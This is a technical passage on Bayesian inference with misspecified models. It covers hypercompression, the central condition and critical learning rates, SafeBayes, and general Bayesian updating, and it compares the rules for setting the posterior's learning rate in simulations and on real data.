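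The prior mattered in one case. With a prior that follows recommendations by Raftery and colleagues from 1997, ordinary Bayes worked well when half the points were easy, but it failed badly again when the share of easy points was somewhat higher.

Grünwald and van Ommen also tried the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which score a regression by its fit minus a penalty for its number of parameters, and several forms of cross-validation on the same data. All of these methods, which are outside Bayesian inference, had severe problems choosing the number of variables. The design is evidently hard for model selection in general, so Bayes' rule is only partly responsible for the ordinary posterior's poor results.

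There is less evidence from real data. In the 2014 version of their work, Grünwald and van Ommen said further study was needed to determine whether similar failures occur in real data, and van Ommen wrote a year later that nobody knew. Their 2017 article cites a master's thesis by de Heide (2016), who fitted regressions with trigonometric functions to daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and to air pollution measurements from London. The noise in both data sets appeared to vary with the input. Ordinary Bayes overfitted, and a smaller exponent predicted substantially better. Grünwald and van Ommen call this a preliminary report. The results make the failure plausible outside simulations, but they cannot confirm that hypercompression was the cause, because the KL-optimal distribution is unknown for real data.

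### Mixture models grow for another reason

A wrong model can also lead the posterior to favour ever greater complexity without hypercompression. A finite mixture model describes a population as a number of groups, each with its own distribution, often a normal one. For example, biologists use such models to count cell types. A common approach is to put a prior on the number of groups and interpret the posterior. Nobile showed in 1994 that this posterior concentrates on the true number of groups if their distributions have the assumed shape.

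Practitioners have long suspected that the posterior overestimates the number of components when their assumed shape is wrong. In *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) prove that, under their conditions, if the assumed shape is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any fixed number of components tends to zero as data accumulate. They illustrate the problem with gene-expression data from mouse cortex and lung tissue.

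A population with one skewed group shows why this happens. A single normal distribution fits it poorly, two fit better, and three better still. No finite number of normal distributions reproduces the skewed shape exactly, so with enough data the better fit from adding another always outweighs the penalties from the prior and the extra parameters. The inferred number of groups therefore keeps rising as data accumulate, even though the population has only one.

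In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, the large models gain probability because their bad members combine into a good forecast, even though no member is better than the four-variable rule. In the mixture case, the larger models do contain members closer to the truth. The full model, with no limit on the number of components, is convex, since a mixture of two finite mixtures is another finite mixture. Its misspecification is therefore benign, and the posterior can approach the true density while the number of components grows without limit. A fixed exponent below 1 would slow this growth but not stop it, because it shrinks the advantage of each better-fitting mixture by a constant factor, and that advantage still grows in proportion to n.

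## The case for a smaller exponent: critical learning rates and SafeBayes

Hypercompression can happen only if some mixture of the model's members predicts better than the KL-optimal distribution. Grünwald and van Ommen propose removing this possibility with a small exponent. If the exponent is small enough, the power posterior is also the ordinary posterior of a second model that contains the true distribution.

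### A second model with the same posterior

To build the second model, multiply the true density q by the likelihood ratio between θ and the KL-optimal θ₀, raised to the power η:

$$q_\eta(x\mid\theta) = q(x)\left(\frac{p(x\mid\theta)}{p(x\mid\theta_0)}\right)^{\eta}$$

At θ = θ₀ the ratio is 1, so this density is q itself and the second model is correct. At any other θ, the density gives extra weight to the observations that θ predicts better than θ₀ does, and less weight to the rest.

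Now apply Bayes' rule to the second model with the original prior. The factors q(xᵢ) and p(xᵢ | θ₀)^η do not depend on θ, so they cancel:

$$\frac{\pi(\theta)\prod_{i} q_\eta(x_i\mid\theta)}{\int \pi(\theta')\prod_{i} q_\eta(x_i\mid\theta')\,d\theta'} = \frac{\pi(\theta)\prod_{i} p(x_i\mid\theta)^{\eta}}{\int \pi(\theta')\prod_{i} p(x_i\mid\theta')^{\eta}\,d\theta'}$$

The right-hand side is the power posterior. An analyst can compute it without knowing q or θ₀.

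The argument also needs the reweighted densities to be genuine probability densities. If one of them integrates to less than 1, we can assign the missing probability to an extra outcome that never occurs. If it integrates to more than 1, no such device is available. The requirement is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\left(\frac{p(x\mid\theta)}{p(x\mid\theta_0)}\right)^{\eta}\right] \le 1 \quad\text{for every } \theta$$

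Van Erven and colleagues named this the central condition in 2015. It limits how often any member of the model can do much better than the best one, θ₀. By Markov's inequality, the probability that θ's log loss on an observation is at least a/η nats below θ₀'s is at most e^(−a).

When the condition holds, theorems about correct models apply to the second model, so the posterior concentrates on θ₀ if the prior and the richness of the model meet the theorems' usual requirements. Barron's bound also becomes more informative, because no mixture of the reweighted densities can have a lower expected log loss than q. A mixture of bad members can therefore no longer satisfy the bound by predicting better than the best member. Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem requires a similar condition on mixtures of the original densities, which is much harder to meet.

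### The critical learning rate

If the central condition holds at one exponent, Jensen's inequality implies that it holds at every smaller positive exponent. The critical learning rate η̄ is the largest exponent at which it holds. For a correct model, the average ratio at η = 1 is the integral of p(x | θ) over the outcomes that can occur, which is at most 1, so η̄ is at least 1.

Misspecification is benign when the critical rate is at least 1 and bad when it is below 1. In the first case, the average ratio at η = 1 is at most 1 for every member and therefore for every mixture, so by Jensen's inequality no mixture has a lower expected log loss than θ₀. In the second case, the average ratio at η = 1 exceeds 1 for some member, and mixing a little of that member into the KL-optimal distribution lowers the expected log loss.

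In the running example, the model assumes variance 1 and the true variance is 4. Write δ for θ − μ. The log likelihood ratio for an observation x is δ(x − μ) − δ²/2, and averaging over the true distribution gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\left(\frac{p(x\mid\theta)}{p(x\mid\mu)}\right)^{\eta}\right] = \exp\Big\{\frac{\eta\,\delta^2}{2}\,(4\eta-1)\Big\}$$

This is at most 1 exactly when η is at most 1/4, whatever the value of δ. For a parameter one unit from μ, the average is about 4.5 at η = 1, about 1.28 at η = 0.5 and exactly 1 at η = 0.25. At η = 0.25, the reweighted density for θ is normal with mean θ and variance 4, so the second model is the original one with its variance corrected.

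The same ratio of variances appears in one-parameter exponential families, which include the normal, Poisson and Bernoulli models. For these families, *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2019) proves that the critical rate is at most the variance under the KL-optimal distribution divided by the true variance. A Poisson model, for instance, assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean, so if the actual variance is twice the mean, the critical rate is at most 1/2. For normal data and a normal model with a free mean, the critical rate equals the ratio.

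The ratio can also exceed 1. In one example from *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, the model contains every coin with a probability of heads between 0.2 and 0.8, but the tosses always land tails. The 0.2 coin is the best member and predicts every toss better than the others do, so the central condition holds at every exponent. The data are more informative about the best member than the model assumes, which supports an exponent above 1.

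### What a smaller exponent costs

The divergence from q to the reweighted density for θ is η times the original excess loss:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\eta(\cdot\mid\theta)) = \eta\,[L(\theta)-L(\theta_0)]$$

A small exponent therefore makes the members of the second model harder to tell apart. If the posterior concentrates at a rate of (log n)/n in the second model, the corresponding rate for the original distributions is (log n)/(nη). At η = 1/4, the same guarantee requires roughly four times as many observations. This factor does not grow with n, so the smaller exponent only delays concentration.

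Grünwald and Mehta (2016), in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, use this reasoning to derive explicit bounds for every η strictly below the critical rate. The bounds depend on the information complexity, which is the posterior's average excess loss on the data plus 1/(nη) times its KL divergence from the prior. For given data and prior, the power posterior is the distribution that minimizes this sum. In regular models with d parameters, the sum is of order (d/n) log n for a fixed η.

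The basic theorem bounds the expected distance between θ₀ and a parameter drawn from the posterior by a constant times the information complexity. The distance compares the reweighted densities, not the original ones. The constant is 1 when η is half the critical rate η̄ and grows without limit as η approaches η̄. The guarantee is therefore tightest well below η̄, but Grünwald and van Ommen expect actual convergence to be fastest close to η̄.

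Grünwald and Mehta add a witness condition to bound the excess log loss itself. The condition excludes members that are worse than θ₀ only because of enormous losses on extremely rare observations, since a typical data set would contain no evidence against them. It allows some heavy-tailed losses, whereas earlier results of this kind usually required bounded likelihood ratios or exponentially small tails.

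These theorems also give a reason to temper slightly when the model is correct. The critical rate is then usually 1, and the theorems cover every η below 1 but not η = 1. According to Grünwald and van Ommen, Zhang showed in 2006 that any fixed η below 1 ensures concentration in correct models if the prior puts enough probability near the truth. Ordinary Bayes needs further conditions. Without them, the posterior can stay spread over distributions far from the truth even though their average converges to it.

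### How SafeBayes chooses the exponent

The critical rate depends on the unknown true distribution, so an analyst cannot simply calculate it. Grünwald proposed an algorithm called SafeBayes in 2012 to choose η from the data. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments it works as follows:

1. List the candidate exponents 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8), which makes 25 values.
2. For each candidate, compute the power posterior from the first i − 1 observations, starting with the prior alone.
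3. Draw θ at random from that posterior and find its expected log loss on observation i, where the expectation is over the draw.
4. Add up these losses for i = 1 to n, and choose the candidate with the smallest total. If several tie, take the largest.

The total for a given exponent is

$$S(\eta) = \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi_\eta(\cdot\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}\big[-\log p(x_i\mid\theta)\big]$$

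A more conventional Bayesian approach would take the logarithm after averaging, scoring each exponent by the log loss of its mixture forecasts. At η = 1, these losses add up to the free energy. Analysts often choose a prior's parameters this way, a method called empirical Bayes. Here it tends to select an exponent near 1, because hypercompression gives the mixture an excellent score in the very cases where the posterior puts its weight on bad members. SafeBayes scores each member separately, so a good mixture of bad members gets a bad total, as the random draws did in the wrong-model experiment.

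SafeBayes suits people who need a low squared error, a realistic estimate of that error or a posterior near θ₀, and not only forecasts with a low log loss.

A second version, in-model SafeBayes, replaces the random draw with the posterior mean:

$$S_{\text{mean}}(\eta) = \sum_{i=1}^n -\log p\big(x_i\mid \bar\theta_{i-1,\eta}\big)$$

where θ̄ is the posterior mean from the first i − 1 observations. The posterior mean is also a single member of the model, so this score cannot reward hypercompression either. In a linear regression with a fixed noise variance, it amounts to choosing the exponent with the smallest total squared error on successive observations. It tends to need less data than the random-draw version, but the result depends on how we parameterize the model. It also requires that the average of two parameter values be a valid parameter value. And a good posterior mean does not guarantee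 that most of the posterior is near θ₀.

Neither version estimates the critical rate directly. In the running example, a parameter drawn after i observations has a log loss on the next observation of

$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi) + \tfrac12\Big[(x_{i+1}-\bar x_i)^2 + \frac{1}{i\,\eta}\Big]$$

With a very wide prior, the posterior mean is essentially the sample mean, which does not depend on η, and the last term is smallest at the largest exponent. Random-draw SafeBayes would therefore choose η = 1, although the critical rate is 1/4. The in-model score hardly changes with η. Choosing η = 1 does not harm concentration here, because the ordinary posterior already concentrates on μ. The central condition is sufficient for concentration but not necessary. But the 95% interval would contain μ only 67% of the time. SafeBayes addresses overfitting, and calibrated intervals require a different rule.

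### Results in Grünwald and van Ommen's simulations

In the wrong-model regressions, both versions of SafeBayes had far lower squared error than ordinary Bayes and soon settled on the correct four variables. About half the observations in that design are identical and carry little information, so a good method should need about twice as many observations as in the correct-model experiment, and both versions needed roughly that many. Raising the maximum from 50 variables to 100 hardly affected either version. The exponents they selected were consistently below 1, and in the polynomial experiment the random-draw version selected about 0.4 after 100 observations.

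The experiment with a single 50-variable regression shows how the smaller exponent helps. The posterior mean of the coefficients equals the ridge regression estimate, a least-squares fit that penalises large coefficients with weight 1/η. Lowering η from 1 to 0.25 makes this weight four times as large. The posterior becomes wider, but its centre also moves towards zero, and so towards the KL-optimal coefficients, most of which are zero. In the running example, the prior was too weak to move the centre.

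Even if a smaller exponent acts like a stronger prior, choosing the prior's strength in the usual way may not bring the same benefit. Grünwald and van Ommen set the ridge penalty with empirical Bayes, which was the best method in every respect when the model was correct but failed badly when the model was wrong. They also chose η by leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores each observation using a fit to all the others. This failed badly with log loss but worked well with squared error.

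In the ridge experiment, the in-model version of SafeBayes had the smoother decline in squared error but overestimated its own error. The random-draw version estimated its error more accurately, but its squared error rose for a while as data accumulated. In the 2014 version of their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen also tried both methods with a fixed noise variance. One of the four resulting methods, random-draw with fixed variance, was uncompetitive. Its score includes the same kind of spread term that favours η = 1 in the running example.

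When the model was correct, SafeBayes was slightly worse than ordinary Bayes at averaging over regressions of different sizes. In the ridge experiment it was unexpectedly better, and further simulations suggested that this was because the prior allowed for coefficients far larger than the true ones. In simulations that drew the true coefficients from the prior, ordinary Bayes did at least as well as any other method, and SafeBayes usually selected an exponent of 1/2 or 1/4, which made it slightly less accurate.

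That last result limits the use of SafeBayes as a diagnostic, because an exponent of 1/4 can evidently occur even when the model and prior are both correct. Grünwald and van Ommen suggest that a selected exponent well below 1 should prompt an analyst to revise the model, which partly answers the complaint that tempering is a substitute for better modelling.

### Generalized linear models and real data

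A generalized linear model uses a weighted sum of variables to determine the mean of an outcome that need not be normally distributed, such as a count or a yes-or-no answer. De Heide and colleagues prove that such a model has a positive critical rate if it contains the true mean outcome at every input, the outcome has exponentially small tails, and the parameters and inputs stay in a bounded range. The model's noise distribution can otherwise be badly wrong. The expected excess log loss of a draw from the posterior is then at most of order (log n)²/n.

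The first condition is restrictive for yes-or-no outcomes, because the average of such an outcome determines its whole distribution. A model with the correct average at every input is then correct. The theorem therefore gives a useful guarantee for regressions with misspecified noise, but not for a misspecified logistic regression. De Heide and colleagues suspect that the central condition often holds without a correct average, but leave this to future work.

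Their first simulation shows that the earlier failure also occurs with priors that strongly favour small or zero coefficients. They fitted sine and cosine functions to data whose true average was zero everywhere, with about half the points noiseless at the origin. The Bayesian lasso, which uses such a prior, overfitted at η = 1, and its squared error initially rose with the sample size. The horseshoe, another popular prior of this kind, also did badly. At η = 0.25, the lasso gave excellent results, and its predictive variance was nearly constant across inputs, as it is for every member of the model.

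A second simulation compared logistic regression at η = 1 and η = 0.125 with 25 variables, and the smaller exponent gave much lower log loss. De Heide and colleagues describe each label as a fair coin flip regardless of the variables, so the model with all coefficients equal to zero is correct. The prior was also centred on zero. This makes the result weaker evidence than it first appears, because the improvement could come entirely from staying closer to a very good prior. They also chose the exponent themselves instead of learning it with SafeBayes.

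They also returned to the Seattle temperatures and London air pollution data from de Heide's thesis, now holding back part of each data set for testing. SafeBayes selected an exponent below 1 in both cases. The mean squared errors on the test data were:

| | Horseshoe | Bayesian lasso (η = 1) | SafeBayes lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle daily maximum temperature, °C² | 6.53 | 6.16 | 6.04 |
| London nitrogen dioxide, ppm² | 1169 | 1201 | 1142 |

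The reductions relative to the ordinary lasso are about 2% and 5%, which *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* describes as clearly better performance. Tempering helped on both data sets, but neither shows an effect close to the threefold squared error in the wrong-model simulation. Grünwald and van Ommen cite two other groups who reported good practical results with similar methods, one for random forests and one for forecasting electricity consumption.

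### Computing cost, data order and missing proofs

SafeBayes computes a posterior for every candidate exponent and every prefix of the data. With 25 candidates and 100 observations, that is 2,500 posteriors. Linear regression with standard priors has exact formulas for them, so computing them is manageable. Most other models need a separate sampling run for each posterior, and *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* calls the algorithm "computationally very slow". The list of candidates can be short, since Grünwald showed in 2012 that exponentially decreasing candidates are enough.

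The selected exponent also depends on the order of the data, even if the order is arbitrary. Grünwald and van Ommen replaced the successive prefixes with leave-one-out cross-validation, still scoring either a random draw or the posterior mean, and got very similar results. The cross-validation version does not depend on order, but the existing theory does not cover it. An older method by Grünwald also avoids the problem, but it applies only to models with countably many members and has no obvious efficient implementation.

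The theory of SafeBayes has a gap. Grünwald's 2012 theorem shows that the selected exponent leads to concentration on the KL-optimal distribution, but it assumes that the density ratio between any two members of the model is bounded, which is false for normal regressions. The theorem also applies to the average of the posteriors from all prefixes of the data, not to the final posterior. Grünwald and Mehta's results avoid both restrictions, but they take the exponent as given. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that the two sets of results can be combined, and they describe relying on SafeBayes in the meantime as a leap of faith.

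### When the critical rate is zero

For some models and true distributions, no positive exponent satisfies the central condition. In the two-coin model, if the true probability of heads is 0.6, the average ratio for the worse coin is 0.6 × 4^(−η) + 0.4 × 4^η, which is at most 1 for positive exponents up to about 0.29. This upper limit, the critical rate, falls to zero as the true probability approaches 0.5. If the observations in the running example came from a Student-t distribution, its heavy tails would make the average ratio infinite at every positive exponent.

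Grünwald and Mehta's reply is to weaken the condition and let η shrink as data accumulate. The weaker conditions allow the average ratio to exceed 1 slightly, by an amount that depends on η, and a related version allows heavy tails. A number κ between 0 and 1 describes how favourable the problem is. For regular models that also meet the witness condition, the suitable exponent and the resulting bound on excess loss scale as

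$$\eta \propto n^{-(1-\kappa)/(2-\kappa)}, \qquad \text{excess loss} \approx n^{-1/(2-\kappa)}$$

up to logarithmic factors. At κ = 1, the exponent stays constant and the excess loss falls like 1/n. At κ = 0, both fall like 1/√n. For the fair coin, an exponent proportional to 1/√n keeps the odds between the two members moderate however long the tosses continue, which no fixed exponent can do. The price is no longer a constant factor: in the least favourable case, halving the excess loss takes four times as much data instead of twice as much.

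Under the literal definition, the critical rate for the wrong-model regression is also zero, because its noise variance is unknown and half its points are noiseless. For a member with the correct coefficients, the density at the noiseless points grows without limit as its noise variance shrinks. At η = 0.25, the average ratio exceeds 1 once the standard deviation is below one sixteenth of the KL-optimal value, and a smaller exponent only moves this threshold closer to zero. A lower limit on the variance would remove the problem. Grünwald and van Ommen imposed none, but their prior gave extremely small variances almost no probability. The central condition does not depend on the prior, so it can fail because of members that hardly affect the posterior. Tempering can still work well in such cases.

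## General Bayesian updating and the rules for setting its scale

Grünwald argues for a smaller exponent based on where the posterior concentrates. Other researchers reached the same formula by asking what a posterior can mean when no member of the model is true. If θ does not label the distribution that generated the data, a claim such as "θ is probably between 2 and 3" needs some other meaning. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, define θ through a loss function and argue that there is only one coherent way to update beliefs about it, up to the choice of a positive exponent. Statisticians have since proposed many rules for choosing that exponent.

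### Beliefs about the parameter with the lowest expected loss

Let ℓ(θ, x) be the loss of parameter θ on observation x, and let θ₀ be the parameter with the lowest expected loss under the true distribution. With log loss, θ₀ is the parameter of the model distribution closest to the true distribution in KL divergence. With absolute loss, |θ − x|, it is the population median. Either way, θ₀ exists whether or not any model is right, so a prior π can express beliefs about it.

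Bissiri and colleagues treat the choice of a posterior as a decision. Each candidate distribution ν over θ has a cost:

$$\int \ell(\theta,x)\,\nu(\theta)\,d\theta + D(\nu,\pi)$$

The first term is the average loss on the data when θ comes from ν. The second is a penalty for moving away from the prior. The posterior is the ν that minimizes their sum.

They then require updating to be coherent. An analyst who updates on x₁, and then uses the result as the prior for x₂, must reach the same beliefs as one who updates once on the total loss ℓ(θ, x₁) + ℓ(θ, x₂). They prove that D must therefore be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ν from π.

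The reason is easiest to see for penalties of the form ∫ g(ν/π) π dθ, where g is a convex function. At the minimum, ℓ + g′(ν/π) has the same value for every θ. So ν/π = k(c − ℓ), where k is the inverse of g′ and c is a constant that makes ν integrate to one. Two successive updates multiply two such ratios, so coherence requires

$$k(c_1-\ell_1)\,k(c_2-\ell_2) = k(c_{12}-\ell_1-\ell_2)$$

whatever values the two losses take. Only an exponential function turns sums into products in this way. Its inverse g′ is then a logarithm, and the penalty is the KL divergence times a positive constant.

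With penalties other than KL, the result depends on whether the observations are processed one at a time or together, even in small examples. Suppose two parameter values start with equal probability, and the loss on each of two observations is 0.5 higher for the second value than for the first. Under the penalty ½∫(ν/π − 1)²π dθ, two successive updates give the first value a probability of 0.742, but a single update on the total loss gives 0.750. Under the KL penalty, both methods give 0.731.

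With that penalty, the cost of ν rearranges to

$$\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\hat\nu) - \log\int e^{-\ell(\theta,x)}\pi(\theta)\,d\theta, \qquad \hat\nu(\theta) \propto \pi(\theta)\,e^{-\ell(\theta,x)}$$

The second term does not depend on ν, and the first is zero only at ν = ν̂. The posterior is therefore the prior times exp(−loss), rescaled to integrate to one. This is the Gibbs posterior, and it exists whenever the integral of the prior times exp(−loss) is positive and finite.

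Besides coherence, the derivation assumes that the data affect beliefs only through the loss, that the two costs add, and that expected loss is the right measure of fit. Bissiri and colleagues defend adding the costs because the data are independent of the information behind the prior, and they defend expected loss by citing von Neumann and Morgenstern's decision theory. Learning theorists had already reached the same formula in PAC-Bayes theory by minimizing an upper bound on expected loss. Bissiri and colleagues reply that minimizing a bound does not by itself make the result a belief. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, take the claim about belief literally and hold that anyone who adopts such a posterior must be willing to bet at its odds.

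### A median without a model

Suppose five people wait 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 hours for a service, and we want to estimate the population median. With a flat prior, the Gibbs posterior for absolute loss is proportional to exp(−Σ|θ − xᵢ|). The total loss is 11 at θ = 3 and 13 at θ = 5, so the posterior density at 3 is e², or about 7.4, times the density at 5.

This posterior needs no model of waiting times, and it is insensitive to extreme values. If the longest wait had been 90 hours instead of 9, the total loss would have risen by 81 for every θ up to 9, so the odds of θ = 3 against θ = 5 would have stayed the same. The sample mean, where a normal model would centre its posterior, would have risen from 4 hours to 20.2.

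But if we record the same waits in minutes, every loss becomes 60 times as large, and the odds rise from e² to e¹²⁰, or about 10⁵² to 1, even though the data and the question are the same. The posterior therefore needs a scale w in front of the loss, just as a power posterior has η in front of the log loss. Doubling w squares the odds that the data contribute and roughly halves the posterior variance in large samples, but it does not change which parameter minimizes the loss.

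Log loss does not have this problem with units. Changing the units multiplies every density by the same factor, which adds the same constant to the log loss of every θ. A density must also integrate to one, whereas a loss function, as Jewson and colleagues point out, can be arbitrarily large or small.

Bissiri and colleagues grouped sixteen southern US states by their Republican vote in eighteen presidential elections, using the sum of squared deviations from group means as the loss. They set the scale, w, by deciding how strongly to favour a grouping that fits so well that a random one would rarely match it. Two definitions of "rarely" gave w = 0.0036 and w = 0.0012, and they described the result as quite stable. However, tripling w cubes the odds from the data, so odds of 100 to 1 at the smaller value become a million to 1 at the larger.

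### Why the argument does not favour a value below 1

With log loss and w = 1, exp(−loss) is the likelihood, and the general update is Bayes' rule. The argument therefore supports the ordinary posterior as a coherent statement of belief about the KL-optimal parameter, even when the model is wrong. Bissiri and colleagues (2013) treat the update with log loss as fully specified and raise the problem of scale for other losses.

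Wu and Martin note that multiplying the log loss by a constant does not change its minimizer either, and they conclude that a misspecified likelihood should also have a learning rate. On that reading, any positive exponent is coherent if it stays the same throughout, so η = 4 is as coherent as η = 1/4. Arguing for a particular value requires an aim beyond coherence.

One aim in setting w is to express the analyst's own judgement about the strength of evidence. The data change the log odds of θ against θ′ by w[ℓ(θ′, x) − ℓ(θ, x)], so an analyst can fix w for every data set by saying how much one imagined data set should change those odds. Bissiri and colleagues also suggest setting w by how many observations the prior is worth.

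Another of their suggestions is to choose w so that, before any data arrive, the expected weighted loss from one observation equals the expected fall in log prior density from its peak. For a normal prior and squared-error loss, (θ − x)², this gives w = 1/(2σ²), where σ² is the true variance of the observations. In the running example, where the true variance is 4 and the model assumes 1, this means η = 1/4. With a flat prior the rule gives w = 0, and they advise against using it there.

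### The sandwich covariance

The spread of a posterior used as a confidence statement should match how much the estimate varies across data sets. Let J be the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss at θ₀, and let G be the covariance matrix of the loss gradient ∇ℓ(θ₀, x) across observations.

The estimate θ̂ minimizes the total loss, so the gradients at θ̂ add up to zero. Expanding them around θ₀ gives

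$$0 = \sum_{i=1}^n \nabla\ell(\hat\theta,x_i) \approx \sum_{i=1}^n \nabla\ell(\theta_0,x_i) + nJ(\hat\theta-\theta_0)$$

and therefore

$$\hat\theta-\theta_0 \approx -J^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla\ell(\theta_0,x_i), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac1n\,J^{-1}GJ^{-1}$$

Statisticians call J⁻¹GJ⁻¹ the sandwich covariance because G sits between two copies of J⁻¹. The derivation requires J to be invertible, so it does not cover singular models such as neural networks.

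Near θ̂ the total loss is approximately quadratic with curvature nJ, so the posterior covariance is about J⁻¹/(nη), which does not depend on G. If the loss is log loss and the model is correct, J and G are equal, the sandwich reduces to J⁻¹, and η = 1 gives the right width. When the model is wrong, J and G generally differ. With a single parameter, the posterior variance matches the sandwich variance at η = J/G.

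In the running example, the loss has curvature 1 and its gradient, θ − x, has variance 4, so J/G gives the familiar η = 1/4. For a median with absolute loss, the gradient is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so G = 1. J is twice the population density at the median, and so the matching scale is too. Recording the waiting times in minutes instead of hours divides this density by 60, which exactly offsets losses that are 60 times larger.

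Adding the second measurement, whose true variance is 1, makes J the 2 × 2 identity matrix and gives G the diagonal entries 4 and 1. The two means therefore still need different exponents, 1/4 and 1. Jewson notes that two other approaches, by Giummolè and co-authors and by Frazier and co-authors, do match the whole sandwich covariance. Both change the shape of the log likelihood instead of relying on an exponent.

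### Rules that match the sampling variation

Lyddon, Holmes and Walker proposed in 2019 to match the posterior to a bootstrap, a method that measures variability by perturbing the data. They give the observations random weights, minimize the weighted loss and repeat. In large samples, the results have the sandwich covariance. Their exponent makes the total Fisher information of the power posterior, the trace of its inverse covariance, equal to that of the bootstrap distribution:

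$$\eta = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(JG^{-1}J)}{\mathrm{tr}(J)}$$

Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, starts from the same two normal distributions but compares the gradients of their log densities. Minimizing the average squared difference gives

$$\eta = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(J)}{\mathrm{tr}(G)}$$

A second version weights the difference by J⁻¹ and gives η = d/tr(GJ⁻¹) for d parameters. Minimizing the KL divergence from the bootstrap-type distribution to the power posterior gives the same value. With one parameter, all three formulas reduce to J/G. Onizuka proves that with more parameters, tr(J)/tr(G) never exceeds Lyddon and co-authors' exponent, but the second version has no such guarantee.

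Syring and Martin, also in 2019, chose η to achieve the desired coverage. Their algorithm, generalized posterior calibration, draws many bootstrap samples from the data and computes a 95% posterior region from each. It lowers η if fewer than 95% of these regions contain the original estimate and raises it if more do. The algorithm needs no formula for the sandwich, but it must compute a new posterior for each bootstrap sample at each trial value of η.

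These rules disagree about the two means, even with unlimited data:

| Exponent | How it arises | Coverage for the first mean | Coverage for the second mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Match the first mean only | 95% | above 99.9% |
| 0.36 | 95% coverage for a joint region | 90% | 99.9% |
| 0.40 | Both of Onizuka's versions | 88% | 99.8% |
| 0.625 | Lyddon and co-authors' information matching | 78% | 99% |
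| 1 | Bayes' rule, or match the second mean only | 67% | 95% |

Lyddon and co-authors' rule averages the two inverse variances, so the precisely measured mean has more influence. The two versions of Onizuka's rule average the variances themselves, which gives the poorly measured mean more influence and produces wider posteriors.

Holmes and Walker's earlier rule, from *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model* (2017), has a different aim. They choose η so that the data are expected to teach us as much as they would if the model were correct and we used Bayes' rule. Their measure of learning is the squared change in the gradient of the log density from prior to posterior, averaged over the prior. For a prior with mean m and variance v in the running example, this gives

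$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{4+c}}, \qquad c = v + (\mu-m)^2$$

With a wide prior, c is large and η is close to 1 (c = 100 gives η = 0.985). Even at c = 0, the rule gives η = 1/2, which is twice the value needed for coverage.

### How the rules performed in simulations

Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with the rules of Holmes and Walker, Lyddon and co-authors, and Syring and Martin. They first tested the one-parameter normal example at several ratios of assumed to true variance. All four rules gave good coverage when the ratio was near 1. As the true variance grew relative to the assumed one, coverage fell for SafeBayes and for Holmes and Walker's rule but stayed at 95% for the other two.

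Next they fitted a regression with four coefficients to data whose noise depended on the first predictor. In the most severe setting, the noise had standard deviation 0.01 for the lowest 5% of that predictor, 0.1 for the middle 90% and 1 for the highest 5%. The results for nominal 95% regions, over 1,000 data sets, were:

| Rule | Average η, n = 100 | Coverage, n = 100 | Average η, n = 400 | Coverage, n = 400 |
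|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Lyddon and co-authors | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

The posterior means had the same squared error under all four rules, so the exponent affected only the posterior's width. Lyddon and co-authors' rule performed worst, although it is designed to match the sandwich covariance. It requires an estimate of G⁻¹, and when some gradients vary very little, a small error in G becomes a large error in its inverse. Its exponent was still falling at n = 400. Skewed errors and milder forms of unequal noise caused few problems for any of the rules. Heavy-tailed errors mainly affected Lyddon and co-authors' rule, whose coverage fell to 81% in the worst case.

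Onizuka's simulations support the same conclusion. With 100 observations and unequal noise, his two versions achieved about 92% coverage, against 45% for Lyddon and co-authors' rule. With 1,000 observations, coverage was about 92% and 79%. He lists the noise levels from Wu and Martin's mildest setting, but his results fit their most severe one. A normal model with a single noise variance estimated it at about 0.057, and the average variance is 0.059 in the severe setting and 0.28 in the mild one. If the listed levels are a mistake, the two studies agree closely about Lyddon and co-authors' rule.

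Intervals from that normal model with an estimated variance covered their target only 77% to 81% of the time. Estimating the variance fixes the running example, but it was not enough here because the noise depended on the predictors.

Onizuka's rule is also much faster than bootstrap calibration. On publication data for 915 biochemists, it took under 2 seconds, while Syring and Martin's algorithm took about 26 minutes. The exponents were 0.32 and 0.45, respectively, and Onizuka's second version gave 0.46. θ₀ is unknown for real data, so nobody can tell which exponent had the best coverage. Wu and Martin recommend Syring and Martin's algorithm for calibration, but note that it still lacks a formal proof.

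### When the loss has the wrong minimizer

None of these rules helps if θ₀ is not the quantity of interest. Wu and Martin show this with the minimum clinically important difference, the smallest improvement on a medical measure that patients notice. It is the cutoff on that measure that best predicts whether a patient reports feeling better. One can estimate it indirectly by fitting a logistic regression and finding the value at which the predicted probability is one half.

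Wu and Martin simulated patients whose probabilities did not follow the logistic curve. In the most severe case, coverage was 73–75% with 100 patients and 23–29% with 400, whichever rule set η. The logistic model's best cutoff was not the true one, so more data only narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

They then replaced the likelihood with misclassification loss, which is 1 if a cutoff predicts a patient's report wrongly and 0 otherwise. The clinical difference is, by definition, the cutoff that minimizes the expected loss. When Syring and Martin's algorithm set the scale, the Gibbs posterior's 95% interval covered the true value 96% of the time at 400 patients. SafeBayes set the scale near 1 for the same loss, and coverage was 62%.

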